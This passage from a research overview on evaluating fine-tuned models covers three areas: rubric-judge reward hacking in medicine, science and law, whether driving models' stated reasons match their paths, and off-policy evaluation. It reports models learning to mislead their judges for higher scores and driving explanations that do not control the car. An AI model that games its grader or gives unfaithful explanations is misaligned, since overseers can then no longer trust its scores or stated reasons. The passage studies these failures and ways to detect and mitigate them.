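The weak judge agreed with the reference judges on 83% of criteria, but by the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was for criteria that all three reference judges rejected. For larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when the weak judge was used in medical training.

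The rate does not measure how much of the whole score is false, because it leaves out criteria that the judge credited from the start. It can also rise just because real improvements become rarer. The reference judges' scores for the medical model trained with the weak judge still rose from 24.6% to a peak of 37.9%, then fell to 36.0%.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and a different judge. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%.

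It is less clear that the 15% to 28% under the strong judge is all exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert marks in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. On this evidence, the reference judges match experts no better than the strong judge does, so some of the criteria they reject may have been met.

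### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and all three reference judges refused it. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort these errors, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented and concern ending a lease early.

| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | What the judge wrongly accepts |
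|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States the notice period and that notice must be in writing | Only the notice period |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the tenant must keep paying rent | Advice to keep paying, with no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Identifies the clause that allows early termination | A general discussion of ending leases |

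The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. The most common error, at 32.9%, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Splitting such criteria in two would be an obvious way to reduce this error, although the team did not test it.

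### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

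The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The rubrics help explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The trained model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. Its answers also nearly tripled in length. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easy, but listing every way an answer might mislead is impossible.

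Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones, but answers that met more of the inclusion criteria did not have a higher share of false claims. The number of false claims would still matter in law, because a memo with three times as many statements and the same error rate has three times as many errors to find.

The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours short answers. No doctors compared the two models' answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

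Overall quality still fell with the strong training judge, but by less than with the weak one. The fall was roughly half as large in medicine, and 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science.

A rubric can also reward a mistake directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on questions that demand a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials and gave no such figure. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no probability scored 36.

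Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 such tasks, and had another model write unsupported answers to exploit the rubrics. The unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. When three of the models were told to reward faithful use of the evidence, this still happened on 22%, 36% and 49% of the 45 hardest tasks.

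These percentages depend heavily on which model is used to classify answers as unsupported. For one set of 45 answers, changing only that model raised the rate from 33% to 76%. The study also involved no training, so it shows that these weaknesses exist but not how often a model would learn to exploit them during training. The problem is still relevant to law, because clients often want a definite answer that the documents can't support.

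### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges at first seem to prevent reward hacking. All the models trained against judges that scored without reasoning first ended up reward hacking, and a larger judge only delayed it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 0.878 to 0.897 but did not prevent the hacking either. But the models trained against reasoning judges that had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

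When the team inspected 100 examples from one of these models, they found that it consistently got high scores by misleading the judge, gpt-oss-120b, instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to counter this, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, which uses different questions and compares answers in pairs. The trained model had only 8 billion parameters, but it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above the much stronger Gemini 2.5.

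The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, so they may have shared its weaknesses. If so, gpt-oss-120b would be likely to overrate the same outputs they did. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so the result does not show whether a judge from another company would have overrated the outputs as easily. But it does show that a stronger judge's scores can rise without the answers improving, even when that judge did not score the answers in training. Reading a sample of the outputs revealed the problem, which was not visible in the scores.

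### Detecting when training goes wrong

Using reference judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, makes it less likely that they all share a weakness. It is also expensive. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team could afford it only for periodic checks. These checks can show when to stop training, but they do not improve the training reward.

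Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

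If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same text without seeing the rubric as it would with it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the reference judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop. The practical gain was modest, though. In tests on three sizes of model, stopping when the gap peaked left the reference score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training score.

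The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how well the model has learned to follow its rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero throughout training, even though the reference judges preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. To compute the gap, a developer needs the model's token probabilities, which are available for open-weight models.

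Training records can also help detect hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for a feature unrelated to quality, such as certain words or self-praise. Because they knew which feature earned the bonus, they could estimate when the model began to exploit it. Exploitation began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

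An AI agent that hadn't been told about the bonus then compared early and late outputs to find where the hacking began. The agent's best version misjudged the start by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately each missed three of the six cases. Real biases are harder to find than planted ones because several can occur together. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

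### Making the rubric harder to exploit

At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of a rubric's criteria and scores every answer in the group on the rest. If one criterion rewards a tidy summary, a model gains nothing from writing one when that criterion is removed. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and the final evaluation still uses the full rubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The scores below are Claude's, for a model with 8 billion parameters on questions from outside the training set:

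| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline late in training but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have given a better score (67.5%) than continuing to train with dropout (57.4%), but finding the peak requires the stronger judge or another reliable signal. Dropout is therefore most useful as protection against training for too long.

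Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Removing similar criteria together also helped. If two criteria test the same thing and each is independently removed 50% of the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the model can usually still earn credit for what they test. If they are removed as a pair, both disappear 50% of the time. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because those were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

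Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repairing rubrics before training. In one of its examples, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia still gets full marks, because the rubric checks only the capital. In another, a criterion asks for a definition without saying what a correct one must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

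One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric, and another confirms that the answer has a serious fault. A third revises the rubric to catch the fault. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain seems to come from better criteria. Rubric Armor also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures when its rubrics were used to train three small models.

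These were general chat tasks, and the team did not measure exploitation during training. The gains held up after adjustments for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that the method reduces hacking. The method also depends on models to find and confirm faults, so it can miss any that those models don't recognise.

### What is known about law

The exploitation rates, the share of each type of judging error, and the results for the self-internalization gap and Rubric Dropout all come from medicine and science. The direct evidence from law is narrower, and includes the model that learned to repeat real statutes and the one that mentioned fewer issues after training.

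In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised fine-tuned model with GRPO on Chinese civil liability cases, rewarding only the final outcome. The model's score for the judgment, which the reward measured, rose from 36.1 to 37.6. Its scores for two parts of the reasoning that the reward ignored fell slightly, from 39.0 to 36.5 for identifying the disputed issues and from 39.4 to 37.9 for statutes.

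The team then replaced the outcome reward with a reward model, a grader trained on rubric scores to rate better reasoning higher. This raised the judgment score to 38.5 and kept the statute score at 39.6, but the score for disputed issues still fell to 37.3. On a separate set of legal tasks, a similar reward model raised the average score from 60.6 to 66.7, while an outcome reward raised it only to 60.9. The differences on the civil cases are small, and the experiment did not measure how often the judge gave credit that better judges would not.

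The three kinds of judging error probably occur in law too, since legal criteria often combine several requirements and depend on exact wording. Their rates could be quite different, because they vary with the judge, the rubrics and the length of the work. GPT-5 Mini, apparently the judge in Applied Compute's legal training, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges on 91.0% of medical criteria and 90.4% of science criteria, much closer to the strong judge's agreement rates than to the weak judge's. If lawyers re-marked a sample of the criteria that Applied Compute's model met only after training, the share they rejected would be an exploitation rate for legal work.

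## Testing real-time driving decisions

Each driving decision changes the situation that the next one has to handle. If a car drifts left, its cameras show a different view a second later, and the model has to steer from there. A test that grades each decision separately can miss how one decision affects the next.

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, now take in camera images and write a short explanation before they choose a path. Developers have trained several of them with GRPO. Testers can check the explanation as well as the path, because the stated reason can be wrong even when the path is safe.

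### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the model a recorded moment from a human's drive and compares the path it predicts with the path the human took. The usual score is the average distance between the two paths over the next few seconds. The car never follows the predicted path, so the next test moment starts from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the model's decisions control the car, in a simulator or on a road, and each new decision starts from wherever the last one left the car.

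Suppose a model steers 20 centimetres too far left every second. An open-loop test keeps putting the car back in the human driver's position, so the error always looks small. In a closed-loop test, the car is two metres off after ten seconds, probably in the next lane. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that training data contains few examples of recovering from such mistakes, so the model may not have learned how to get back.

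Distance from a human driver's path is a rough measure of how safe a decision is. A one-metre error is harmless on an empty road but can kill a cyclist. A model that waits behind a cyclist also scores poorly if the human overtook, even if both choices were safe.

Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop, such as the popular benchmark NAVSIM. The model plans once, and NAVSIM simulates that plan for a few seconds to check for collisions and other faults. Yang and colleagues class the original version as open-loop because the model can't revise its plan and other road users don't react. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. In the results Yang and colleagues collected, MindDriver came closer than AutoVLA to the human path on recordings (0.33 metres against 0.40), but it succeeded in only 39.6% of Bench2Drive's scenarios, against 57.7% for AutoVLA.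 This comparison is loose because the developers may have trained different versions for the two tests.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled example. The researchers reconstructed real streets in a simulator and added a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. They trained AutoVLA to copy a rule-based driver that slows down before reaching the vehicle and brakes when the pedestrian appears. This was supervised training, not RFT, but the testing problem is the same.

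Five rounds of training raised AutoVLA's collision-free rate in open-loop tests from 26.1% to 57.9%. In closed-loop tests, however, training reduced its share of safe passages from 59.5% to 22.7%, and it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6%. Two further rounds of training in closed loop raised safe passages to 78.5%.

A closed-loop test can still mislead if it counts only collisions. The original version of another model, LAW, completed no safe passages and avoided hitting the pedestrian only because it hardly moved. Luo and colleagues therefore paired every scene with the same scene without the pedestrian. When they trained a third model, ReCogDrive, without the pedestrian-free scenes, its open-loop collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress through scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4%, because it had learned to brake whether or not anyone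 was there.

### How Alpamayo-R1 works

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA reasoning model for driving. The model receives images from two front-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the car's motion over the previous two seconds. It can also take a route instruction. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, then outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds, with ten points per second.

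The model takes 99 milliseconds, just under the 100 that NVIDIA gives as the typical limit for real-time driving. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. The explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds for about 40 tokens, so at that rate one more token would exceed the limit. Without an explanation, the model takes 29 milliseconds. A separate component generates the path, because writing it out token by token would take 222 milliseconds instead of about 9.

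NVIDIA first trained the model on recorded drives with explanations, most of them written by other models such as GPT-5. It then used GRPO with three rewards:

- A larger reasoning model compares the explanation with a reference explanation for the same moment and scores it from 0 to 5.
- A program translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "stop" or "steer left". It gives 1 if the explanation describes the same behaviour and 0 if it does not.
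- A formula penalises the path for its distance from the human's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

The model produces several explanations and paths for each recorded moment, all of which can be scored without moving the car. The rewards are therefore open-loop, even though the finished model has to drive in closed loop.

A rule-based collision check also requires the positions of everything near the path, which are expensive to label. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judge could grade paths from a camera image instead. General-purpose models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judged collisions correctly only 59% to 64% of the time, while a specialised judge with 1 billion parameters reached 80.6%.

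When Chen and colleagues used the specialised judge as a training reward, the NAVSIM scores of three driving models rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points. A judge that gets one collision verdict in five wrong can apparently still be useful in training. But most of the judge's training labels came from NAVSIM's own scoring rules, so the test was not independent of the reward.

### What each reward changed

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters:

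| Training | Average path error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the reasoning score by 45%, but the path got slightly worse and matched the explanation less often. The model had learned to write better explanations without learning to act on them. Adding a reward for paths that matched the explanation fixed this, and adding a reward for path quality then led to the largest drop in close encounters.

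The 7-centimetre increase in path error could be noise, since NVIDIA gives no margin of error for it. The nine-point drop in matching is more convincing. The rise in the reasoning score is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the same model graded the reasoning in training and in this test.

For closed-loop testing, NVIDIA used AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and generates new camera views when the car leaves the original path. The test had 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The reasoning model left the road in 11% of them and had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 17% and 4% for a version trained to output only a path.

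*Alpamayo-R1* reports these differences as reductions of 35% and 25%, but the 25% reduction amounts to about one scenario out of 75. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the distances for the two versions were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

The reasoning model in this comparison also seems to be the version from before reinforcement learning, so the result shows the value of learning to reason rather than of RFT. The simulation is limited too, because other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and NVIDIA excluded events in which the car was more than four metres from its recorded path.

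Another experiment in the paper shows that a small change in open-loop error can accompany a large change in closed-loop performance. Replacing the token-by-token path with the faster component lowered the open-loop error by only 5%, from 0.68 to 0.64 metres, but more than doubled the distance between at-fault events in the simulator, from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. The open-loop measure also favours the model, because it counts only the best of six predicted paths and a car can drive only one.

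NVIDIA also drove a test car with the model in city traffic and reports that nobody had to intervene, but it doesn't say how far the car drove.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the car

An explanation is most useful for validation if it reflects how the model chose the path. Suppose a model says it is slowing for a pedestrian but would have slowed at that junction anyway. Its explanation is then a poor guide to what the car will do when a pedestrian appears elsewhere. NVIDIA's reward for matching can't rule this out, because a model can earn it by describing a path it chose for other reasons.

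*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 recorded moments to compare Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two models' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The study also checked which model's path was closer to the human's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the explanation was no better or had become worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the explanation had also improved, so path and explanation are probably linked to some degree. The 200 moments, split among several categories, are too few to establish how closely.

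The team then trained a grader called Pinocchio to check each step in the reasoning, including whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Using this grader as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over an existing method that aligns reasoning with action, and by 18% over training on path error alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as well to artificial images of rare situations.

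Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose action depends on its stated reasons will pass all these checks, provided the checks are accurate. But they note that a model can also pass while choosing its path in some other way.

A more direct test is to replace the reasons and see whether the path changes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, in a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced the model's explanation with five others, including one in which the light had turned red and the car had to brake immediately, and two that called for a left or right turn. The new explanations did not change the path, even when the researchers hid both the camera images and the record of the car's motion. They tested only this scene, and the model may behave differently in others, but the result is hard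 to reconcile with the idea that the explanation was controlling the car.

Most of CausalDriveBench is 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for example, the green light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if they stepped out, and a parked car may not matter. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its base, answered 70.6%. They report the difference of 33.7 percentage points as the loss from driving training, which amounts to nearly half of the base model's accuracy.

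Random guessing would have scored 45.8%, so poor causal reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The benchmark marks unreadable answers as wrong, and a model trained mainly to drive may have become worse at answering questions in the required format. Alpamayo-1.5 was better than Cosmos-Reason-2 at predicting the human driver's path, with an average error of 1.31 metres against 1.79. Across the 13 models in the study, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the path.

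Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for matching words to actions caused much of the loss, because it ties the model's reasoning to ordinary driving. They point to OpenREAD, which was rewarded for correct answers separately from the path and lost only 2.3 points compared with its base model. But they did not retrain any model with a different reward, and only three of the models they compared had been through RFT.

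The 33.7-point loss also reflects all of Alpamayo-1.5's driving training, including the supervised part. ReCogDrive lost 8.7 points even though its developers kept its language model fixed during reinforcement learning, so supervised training alone can cause a sizeable loss. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of Alpamayo-1.5's decline came from RFT.

### Five trials on a test track

Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. Each version of the model controlled the car's speed in five trials. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to avoid a collision.

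| Version | Safe passages in the simulator | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop training | 42.9% | 4 of 5 |
| After further closed-loop training | 85.9% | 2 of 5 |

At face value, the wrong version did best in the simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training may have improved the first point of each predicted path but made the later points worse. In the simulator, the car drove only to that first point before the model planned again.

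However, five trials per version are too few to establish even the larger difference, between 1 of 5 and 4 of 5. Together these two versions had five safe passages in ten trials. If training had made no difference, any five of the ten trials would have been equally likely to be the safe ones, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. The original version gets at most one safe passage in 26 of these, and the trained version gets at most one in another 26. Fisher's exact test therefore gives

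p = 52 / 252 ≈ 0.21

so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. For the drop from 4 of 5 to 2 of 5, p is about 0.52. Ten trials per version with the same success rates, 2 of 10 and 8 of 10, would have given a p of about 0.02.

The car's speed provides some further evidence. When the dummy appeared, the original version was typically travelling at 3.98 metres per second and was 1.9 seconds from the dummy's path. After open-loop training, it was typically travelling at 2.87 metres per second and was 3.6 seconds away. This version had also learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle in the simulator, so the improvement on the track is plausible. None of the versions brought the car to a complete stop.

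### What mileage on public roads can show

Serious crashes are rare, so a car can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. The rule of three shows how much a clean record proves. If a type of crash happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

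r ≈ 3 / n

After a million miles without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as three per million miles. To show that a type of crash happens less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. The same rule applies to trials, so if Alpamayo-R1 had had no close encounters in its 75 simulated scenarios, its true rate in such scenarios could still have been as high as 4%.

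The rule assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but a software update or a move to a new city can change it. Miles driven before such a change are therefore weaker evidence about the car's safety afterwards.

Few companies have enough mileage for this kind of evidence, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. By its count, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes that caused injury (82% fewer) and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (95% fewer).

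These figures imply about three of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The rule of three applies only when there are no events, but a similar calculation for three events gives an upper limit of about eight. That would still be about 86% fewer than the human figure, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

More importantly, the comparison may be unfair. Waymo produced the analysis itself, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human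 drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin.

Waymo's record is also only indirect evidence about models that reason in language. Waymo researchers have published a paper on EMMA, a driving model based on a multimodal language model, but that doesn't establish what the taxis use. The crash figures are for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and other software, so they don't show how much a language model contributes to its decisions.

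A system with a good overall record can still fail repeatedly in one situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem continued. The regulator called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars still operate on ordinary streets.

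Waymo's crash statistics could hardly have revealed this problem. Earlier in 2026, Waymo's safety page described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, which exclude freeways. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything also adds nothing to the crash count. Because construction closures are a small part of all driving, a car could handle them badly and still have a low crash rate per mile. Finding such failures requires testing the particular situation, as in the scenes with the hidden pedestrian, and counting near misses and rule violations as well as crashes.

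## Estimating the quality of decisions from records and later outcomes

A simulator can replay a street and let a driving model try again, but nobody has a comparable simulator for a patient's recovery, a person's exercise habits or next month's share prices. To test a model on such decisions, developers usually start with records of what people or older systems decided and what happened next. Like driving logs, these records show only what followed the action taken, so a patient's recovery on drug A doesn't show how the patient would have done on drug B.

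Off-policy evaluation uses the old decision-maker's records to estimate how well the new model would have done. The basic method gives more weight to cases where the old decision-maker did what the new model would probably do.

### Reweighting past decisions

Each recorded outcome gets an importance weight:

weight = new model's probability of the action / old decision-maker's probability of the action

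estimate = average of (outcome × weight)

Suppose a clinic prescribed drug A to 75% of patients with a certain infection and drug B to 25%, and the new model would reverse these shares. Drug A then has a weight of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and drug B has a weight of 3.

| Drug | Outcome (1 = recovered) | Weight | Outcome × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
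| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column averages 0.92, so the estimated recovery rate under the new model is 92%, compared with 75% for the clinic. The method works because the old probability cancels out:

old probability × (new probability / old probability) × average outcome = new probability × average outcome

Adding this up over all the actions gives the new model's expected outcome. But the records must include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. If doctors reserved drug B for patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, drug B will seem worse than it is.

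The 92% estimate also depends almost entirely on the one patient who received drug B. If that patient had not recovered, the estimate would have been 17%. More records improve the estimate, but only slowly when the clinic and the model make very different choices. If the clinic had given drug B to 1% of patients and the model would give it to 90%, one patient on B would count as much as about 890 patients on A.

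Developers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but undercounts the actions that the new model favours most. They can also self-normalise the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. If two of the four patients had received drug B and all four had recovered, the ordinary estimate would be an impossible 167%, while the self-normalised estimate would be 100%.

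Neither adjustment helps with an action that the old decision-maker never took. If the new model would give 30% of patients drug C, which the clinic never used, there are no records of that treatment to reweight, and the true overall recovery rate could lie anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide. A company can prepare for this by letting its current system choose at random between acceptable options in a small share of cases and logging the probability of each choice.

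The problem is worse when the action is a whole written answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model gives each token in a 200-token answer 90% of its old probability, the answer's weight (its new probability divided by its old one) is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that most weights can then be close to zero while a few rare ones are enormous. Many commercial models also don't provide the token probabilities needed to compute the weights.

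### A health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) avoided the token problem by evaluating only two choices a coaching system makes for each reply: whether to use a tool, such as web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Seven students used the coach over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies.

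The researchers estimated how likely the coach had been to make each choice, and capped the weights at 50. For user satisfaction, they used a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with a prediction and corrects it using the records:

estimate = average of (predicted rating for the new choice + weight × (actual rating − predicted rating for the recorded choice))

With enough data, this estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are right. The researchers also adjusted for replies that users had not rated.

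Always using a tool had an estimated overall score of 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). Always using a tool scored slightly lower on satisfaction and lower on the separate score for tool results and engagement (0.229 against 0.328). It ranked higher only in the overall score, so the ranking depends on how that score combines its parts, which are weighted differently for users with low and high health literacy.

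There was also a possible harm that was not visible in the average. Among users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. With seven users in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so this may reflect one person's taste. The study also evaluated each reply separately, so it can't show whether a choice helped later in the conversation or improved anyone's health.

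### Filling gaps in the records

A language model can predict the results of actions that are missing from the records. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) tried this using the records of hospital patients who received potassium or sodium through a drip. The model read a patient's details and predicted the blood level after a dose the patient had not received. A formula then scored the predicted level 1 if it was in the normal range and less if it was outside it.

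In the hardest test, the team used records of patients on low doses to estimate results for patients on high doses, then compared the estimates with those patients' actual results. Adding the model's predictions reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the team used women's records to estimate men's results, there was little error to remove because both groups had received similar doses.

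This approach assumes that the model predicts well for doses the patients didn't receive, although the team could check individual predictions only for doses the patients did receive. It also assumes that one blood level captures what matters. The scoring formula is also lenient, giving about 0.92 to a potassium level one unit below the normal range, even though a level that low can be dangerous.

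Xiang and colleagues address a different case, in which people have rated an old model's answers but not the new model's. Model judges score both sets, and the method corrects their scores on the new answers using their errors on old answers with similar meanings. If the judges give the new answers an average of 0.70 but scored similar old answers 0.10 too high, the corrected estimate is 0.60. The method weights the old answers using optimal transport, which finds the weights that bring them as close as possible to the new answers in a numerical representation of meaning.

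In one test, the method estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of other models. Its estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.6 for the best competing method and 15.3 for a much larger model judge used alone. The method assumes that the old answers cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, and that judges make similar errors on similar answers. The second assumption is risky in law, where adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the advice while barely changing the sentence's numerical representation. The method also covers only single replies, and it was tested against people's preferences rather than the results of following the answers.

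*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks with many steps. It uses recorded runs to train a "world model" that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The new agent then acts inside this simulation. The paper tests the method on tasks such as online shopping and text-based household chores, where the simulated results could be checked against real runs.

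Across six set-ups, the estimated ranking of the agents had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the real ranking. Ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to reverse the order, even though it had the old model's token probabilities.

However, the ranking task was fairly easy, because most of the agents were versions of the same model that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and five of the six set-ups had only five agents to rank. The method also assumes that the recorded runs resemble what the new agent will do, and that small errors in the simulation don't build up over many steps.

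### Noise and delay

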